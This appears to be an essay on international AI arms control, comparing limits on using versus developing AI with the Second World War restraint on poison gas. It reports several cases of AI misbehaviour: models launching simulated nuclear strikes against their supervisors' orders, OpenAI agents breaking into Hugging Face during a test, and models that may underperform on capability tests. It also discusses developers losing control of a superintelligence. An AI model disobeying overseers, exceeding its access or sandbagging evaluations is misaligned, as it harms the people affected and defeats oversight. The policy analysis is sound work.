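In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Dasdan argues that each developer gains by going ahead whatever the others do, even if all of them would be better off stopping together. In theory, rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement by punishing anyone who cheats, but only if they can detect the cheating. Dasdan thinks the conditions for such cooperation do not hold for AI.

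The work on verification suggests that limits on AI development could be checked fairly well, at least for the largest training runs. These need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories. Inspectors could miss some activity as long as they were likely to catch a violator before it got very far.

Dasdan's comparison with earlier weapons also overstates how well the earlier agreements worked, since the Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union. Inspectors now routinely visit chemical plants, even though these plants, like AI data centres, serve both civil and military purposes.

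The paper's main recent example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. This is good evidence that countries at war will not hold back a useful weapon. We can learn little about verification from it, because the two sides had no agreement on drones to verify.

Sceptics can find a stronger argument in the draft agreement itself. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. The Chemical Weapons Convention survived Libya's hidden mustard gas, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, an AI agreement could not survive a single successful violation. It would therefore need much better verification than any arms control treaty has had, for an activity that is in some ways easier to hide.

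The draft would require both the United States and China to consent to any inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies, and might treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. The draft would therefore provide the weakest protection against the two countries best able to build superintelligence.

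With several years of work, inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, but they could only partly verify a limit on research. Delay would make both limits harder to verify, because there would be more chips to find and more efficient ways to use them. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest this assumption is no longer safe. Inspectors might now also have to check whether people were using existing models to do prohibited research, and Scher expects a company would find it very difficult to prove to outsiders that it was monitoring all such use.

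## Whether limits on use alone could work for AI

Governments and companies already forbid some uses of AI but let developers build the systems, much as the Geneva Protocol forbade using gas but not making it. If rivals could rely on these rules the way Germany and its main enemies relied on the ban on gas, they might not need limits on training, which are far more intrusive.

### Limits on use in late 2026

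The European Union has the most developed legal limits. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned practices such as inferring employees' emotions at work and manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material take effect on 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the Act exempts military and national security uses, so we can learn from it how a government can police companies, but not how rival governments might restrain each other.

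The talks on lethal autonomous weapons are much closer to the negotiations of 1925. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

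Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva that November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiating rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

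Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty on AI weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers. A treaty without these opponents would not bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

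The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), one of the main advocates of new rules, is already asking for more than a limit on use. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict both the development and the use of the rest. It also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The main statement on nuclear weapons came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Neither country can check that the other complies, and no binding agreement seems to have followed by late 2026.

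The statement also leaves room for AI in the systems that inform a leader's decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect command systems across the armed forces, including nuclear command and control, and use AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. A president could therefore make the final decision but rely on an AI system's account of whether an attack was under way.

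Simulations give some reason to keep people in charge. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the Claude and Gemini models treated nuclear weapons as legitimate strategic options. GPT-5.2 also used them, but tried to limit strikes to military targets. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. We can't infer from a simulation what a model would do in a real command system, but these results hardly support letting a model make the decision.

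Developers set their own limits on dangerous cyber features. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the highest cyber risk level in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to give more organisations access with fewer restrictions. It can change these rules at any time, and they do not bind its competitors.

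### Six conditions that helped keep gas unused

The wartime record suggests six conditions that made it easier for governments to hold gas without using it:

- Gas did serious harm only when someone decided to use it, apart from accidents such as the one at Bari, which stayed local.
- The victim would probably notice an attack and know who was responsible.
- The victim could reply in kind.
- Using gas first promised only a limited gain.
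- Leaving the gas in storage cost little.
- Political and military leaders controlled the stocks.

No published author seems to have applied this set of conditions to AI. The ratings below are rough judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Condition | Gas, 1939–45 | Autonomous weapons | AI-run cyber attacks | Automated AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
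| Harm needs a decision to use | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No clear moment of use | Not if developers lose control |
| Others notice and attribute use | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Perhaps too late |
| Victim can reply in kind | Yes, between the main enemies | Yes, between strong armies | Sometimes | Yes, but this adds to the danger | Probably not |
| First use brings limited gain | Mostly | Mostly | Usually | Doubtful | No |
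| Leaving it unused costs little | Mostly | No | Partly | No | No, if it seems controllable |
| Leaders control the stock | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Doubtful |

Some of the conditions matter more than others. Gas met all of them fairly well between Germany and the Allies, though a German gas attack on the Normandy beaches might have brought a large gain. In Ethiopia and China, the victims could not retaliate in kind, and the attackers used gas. A technology is therefore probably a worse candidate for a limit on use if its victims cannot retaliate in kind than if, say, leaving it unused means giving up a lot.

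Published comparisons with chemical weapons mostly deal with other questions:

- *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) names early rules on poison gas among limits that states genuinely wanted but could not maintain in wartime. This fits the First World War better than the Second.
- Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, study five arrangements, including the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and conclude that verification is essential. None of the five is a limit on use alone, so their conclusion may not apply to one.
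- Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points and rates AI as the hardest to control on every one.
- Fujimoto and Benz think chemical weapons treaties offer useful lessons but set them aside to concentrate on nuclear weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and cyber attacks

A person still has to activate an autonomous weapon, so most of the harm follows from a human decision, even if nobody chose the particular target. Others will usually notice the strike, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a person approved it. A news article notes that public information often can't settle this.

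Arms inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked alike, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts learned to tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether a drone's software waited for a person's approval. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and Dasdan points out that armies won't share targeting code that could reveal their weaknesses.

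A strong army attacked with autonomous weapons could respond with its own, and a single attack would rarely decide a war. But an army that left these weapons unused could be at a disadvantage. If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the pilot loses control, whereas an autonomous drone can continue its mission. Giving up gas was less of a disadvantage because generals still had high explosives, which they often preferred.

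Leaders may also lose their monopoly on these weapons. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people.

A rule requiring human control would also resemble the wartime rules on bombing and submarines more than the ban on gas, because an enemy would have trouble telling a violation from a mistake. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be somewhat clearer, but investigators would still have to establish that the weapon had chosen its own target.

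AI can probably already cause harm through cyber attacks without anyone deciding to attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while their developers were running a test. Accidents with gas could kill people near a depot or ship, but an AI agent with internet access can reach computers anywhere.

Investigators often work out who was behind a cyber attack, but it can take a long time, and attackers can route their activity through other people's machines. If the attackers use a stolen or openly published model, investigators learn little about who ran it by identifying the model. Governments can retaliate against each other with cyber attacks, but not very effectively against a criminal group that has few computers worth attacking.

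Most single cyberattacks bring a limited gain, which would make a limit on their use easier to keep. However, governments already hack each other regularly, so there is no habit of non-use to preserve. Defenders also need some of the same abilities as attackers, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. A complete ban on using AI to search for flaws would leave defenders worse off.

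### Automated research and superintelligence

Automated AI research involves no conspicuous act comparable to firing a gas shell. An engineer who asks a model to correct a training program is already using AI to build AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work in August 2026, which suggests how ordinary this has become. A rival government would struggle to notice when such work passed an agreed limit.

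If one country broke a limit on using AI to automate AI research, another could reply by automating its own. That would not directly slow the first country's research, whereas a gas attack in reply would have injured the original attacker. If the danger is that AI improves faster than anyone can control it, the reply would increase that danger for everyone.

A company that gave up automated research could also lose customers and investors to a competitor that continued it. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that private companies are leading AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A few executives may control the most capable systems, but political leaders could not order those executives to stop as easily as Hitler or Churchill could withhold permission to use gas.

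A limit on use alone is least suited to superintelligence. If its developers lost control of it, it could cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. If they kept control, it might let them disable an enemy's forces before the enemy could respond. In either case, fear of retaliation, the main reason gas was held in reserve, would not provide the same restraint.

Two countries might build superintelligence at about the same time and then deter each other. This would resemble the wartime balance more closely, but each would have to control its own system and believe that the other could still retaliate. Leaving the systems switched off would be safe enough, but both countries would want to use them for medicine, industry and research, and probably neither would pay to build one it never used.

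### The case for a limit on use

The best argument for limiting use is that a rule can separate harmful from harmless activities even when both rely on the same technology. Dasdan writes that military and civilian AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and concludes that governments cannot restrict one while allowing the other. This is a good objection to a ban on developing military AI, but it is less convincing against a limit on use, which can refer directly to the context. European law, for example, bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons.

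Defining a forbidden use can be hard, though. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years before agreeing on the September 2026 text.

A limit on use would also preserve most of the civil benefits of AI and allow harmless models that a limit on training would rule out. For example, a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not restrict how doctors or engineers use it. The Geneva Protocol similarly put little burden on industry, because it let dye works go on using phosgene.

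Public disapproval may also be easier to direct at a particular use of AI than at AI in general. Dasdan contrasts the stigma of chemical weapons with the prestige of leading AI development, but a country can be proud of its AI companies and still consider it shameful to let a machine decide whom to kill.

Finally, rivals might accept a limit on use when they would accept nothing else. The statement by Biden and Xi supports this, but the Geneva conference counts against it, since the United States and Russia would not commit even to a binding limit on autonomous weapons. Governments seem most willing to forbid uses they do not much want anyway, so the limits on use that rivals accept most readily would probably be those that change their behaviour least. Gas was partly such a case, because many officers thought it was a nuisance.

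### The case against relying on it

"No gas" was a simple rule partly because armies had no everyday reason to release poison gas near an enemy. People constantly use AI for legitimate purposes that often look much like forbidden ones. A request to find weaknesses in a computer network might come from its owner or from an attacker. A rule for AI would therefore usually have to permit some uses and forbid others, which would lead to the disputes about degree that "no gas" avoided.

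*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists the difficulty of drawing such lines among the main obstacles to AI arms control, along with the wide availability of AI and the challenge of verification. It also notes that states generally enforce arms control agreements through reciprocity: each side complies because the other does. For this to work, each side needs a reasonably clear view of what the other is doing. If a government can use AI covertly to attack a power grid or speed up weapons research, its rival may not know when to respond, or may respond to something that never happened.

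If one side gains a decisive lead, its victim may be able to prove that it broke the rule but be unable to retaliate. Better monitoring would not solve this problem. The Ethiopians had plenty of evidence that Italy was gassing them, but it did not help them much. An agreement that starts when both sides are equally strong could therefore fail later if one moves far ahead, even if neither had cheated until then.

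These objections are stronger against some limits on use than others. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches has a good chance of lasting, because a government gains little by breaking it and has reason to fear a machine's mistake. It is much less credible that the leader in AI would keep a promise not to exploit a decisive lead, since it would gain most from breaking that promise when nobody could punish it for doing so.

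### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Fear might still restrain the leaders if the race itself threatened everyone in it, as Katzke and Futerman argue it would in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume, as supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually do, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They do not try to prove either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose the race, for three reasons.

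One reason is the danger of war. Whoever owned a superintelligence that could disable a country's nuclear forces would have that country at their mercy. Russia or China would therefore have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States built one. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win the race themselves. But if they didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Such a large project would be difficult to keep secret, and a close race would leave little time for safety.

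Better security would not necessarily help, because rivals who couldn't keep up with the United States by stealing its research would have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman's second reason is loss of control. AI would probably have to improve very quickly for the winner to gain a decisive lead, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But the faster AI improved, the less time researchers would have to learn how to control each new system. A system powerful enough to defeat other countries' armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it.

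The third reason applies even if the winner keeps control. The few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy while trying to protect it. This should worry American citizens, but it may not deter leaders who expect to be in charge, especially in a country that is already authoritarian.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and races only because it fears the other will. Their example gives one country these payoffs:

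| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(In the usual order of reading, the paper's own table would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The arrangement here follows its verbal definition of a trust dilemma.)

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the country can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This illustrates Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification does not have to be perfect. They argue that the more the two sides gain from mutual restraint, the less trust they need.

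But the required trust also depends on how bad it is to hold back while the rival races. The next table is an extension of their example and changes only that payoff:

| Payoff from holding back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| −7 | 50% |
| −71 | 90% |

A country that expects a victorious rival to dominate it completely would probably choose a number near the bottom of this table, and would then need excellent verification. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is also catastrophic for both sides. If racing together gave each country −70 instead of 1, the required chance would fall from 90 percent back to 11 percent, because joining the race would offer almost no protection. So the result depends on whether a government believes that racing would protect it from a rival already racing.

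Whether limits on use alone could work also depends on what a government would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think it would stop too. Dasdan thinks it would keep going and take the lead, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan agrees that an uncontrolled system would harm the winner as well, but says that governments and companies may underestimate this risk or believe they can manage it.

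A government's confidence that it could control a superintelligence is therefore probably what matters most. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. It would stop if it thought China's chance were below 10 percent, though it might still go ahead if it expected large benefits from winning.

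The argument is also weak when applied to companies that race for revenue. They may not expect to build a decisive weapon, and each new model can bring in money long before anyone reaches superintelligence.

### How this fear differs from the fear of gas

If Katzke and Futerman are right, a race to build superintelligence would create strong mutual fear, mainly of a rival finishing its project. In the Second World War, Germany and the Allies could each keep large gas stocks because neither thought the other's stock alone was worth starting a gas war over, but a nearly finished superintelligence might itself provoke an attack. This fear could support an agreement not to build superintelligence, but not easily an arrangement like the wartime one, in which both sides built the weapon and left it unused.

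Some strategists hope sabotage could replace retaliation. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would respond to any aggressive attempt at AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower could win a nuclear war because the other could always retaliate.

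The timing is different for AI, though. A government that suspected a gas attack could investigate for days and still retaliate. A government that planned to sabotage a superintelligence project would have to act before the project succeeded, perhaps without knowing how close it was. It could lose everything by waiting too long, or start a war by acting on a false alarm.

The fear of gas also came from experience, since Hitler and many senior officers had served in the First World War. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, so fear of it depends on arguments that leaders may reject. Katzke and Futerman write that the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty once leaders shared an understanding of the danger. President Trump's promise in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI suggests that leaders do not yet share that understanding.

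### Combining the two kinds of limit

Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian technology and when the technology is not part of everyday life. Katzke and Futerman therefore propose a mixed approach, with one treaty on developing superintelligence and separate agreements on autonomous drones, automated cyber warfare and systems that could design biological weapons.

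Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both tests, at least until it succeeds. This now seems optimistic. The companies training the most capable commercial models also use them to automate AI research, so it may be hard to tell when an ordinary commercial project becomes a superintelligence project.

With a threshold based on tested abilities, regulators would not have to judge a project's purpose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers as an example, but does not recommend, a rule that would stop the training of a large model once its offensive cyber abilities reached a set level on an objective test. Developers would not need to predict the model's abilities in advance, as long as they tested it often enough during training. But they might design their tests to miss dangerous abilities, or the model might perform worse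 in tests than in actual use.

The six conditions suggest a rough division between the two kinds of limit. This division is an inference from the comparison with gas, not a published proposal:

| Activity | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Limit on use |
| Autonomous weapons | Limit on use, with a ban on those that target people |
| Cyber attacks | Limits on access, and a halt to training above a tested level of ability |
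| Automated AI research | Uncertain, but probably inspection of the largest developers |
| Superintelligence | Limit on development |

By starting with limits on use, governments could begin with promises they are already inclined to keep, and build up the contacts and inspection methods they would need later. Baker found that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones. For example, international inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

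The nuclear record also shows how risky a gradual approach can be. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and Baker says this failure helped persuade governments to strengthen the inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Governments had time to correct those mistakes because neither country had built a bomb yet. They might get no such warning about a secret superintelligence project.

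An effective ban on making gas came almost seventy years after the ban on using it. A mixed agreement for AI could avoid a similar delay by setting the development threshold at the start, before any developer reached it, and requiring training to stop automatically when one did. The EU has a much milder rule of this kind. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the dangers, but does not prohibit training the model.

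Automated research would be hard to fit into an agreement that limits the use of AI but not its development, because a rule against using existing models to build better ones would limit both. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to examine developers' daily work, and much of what they found would be ordinary programming.
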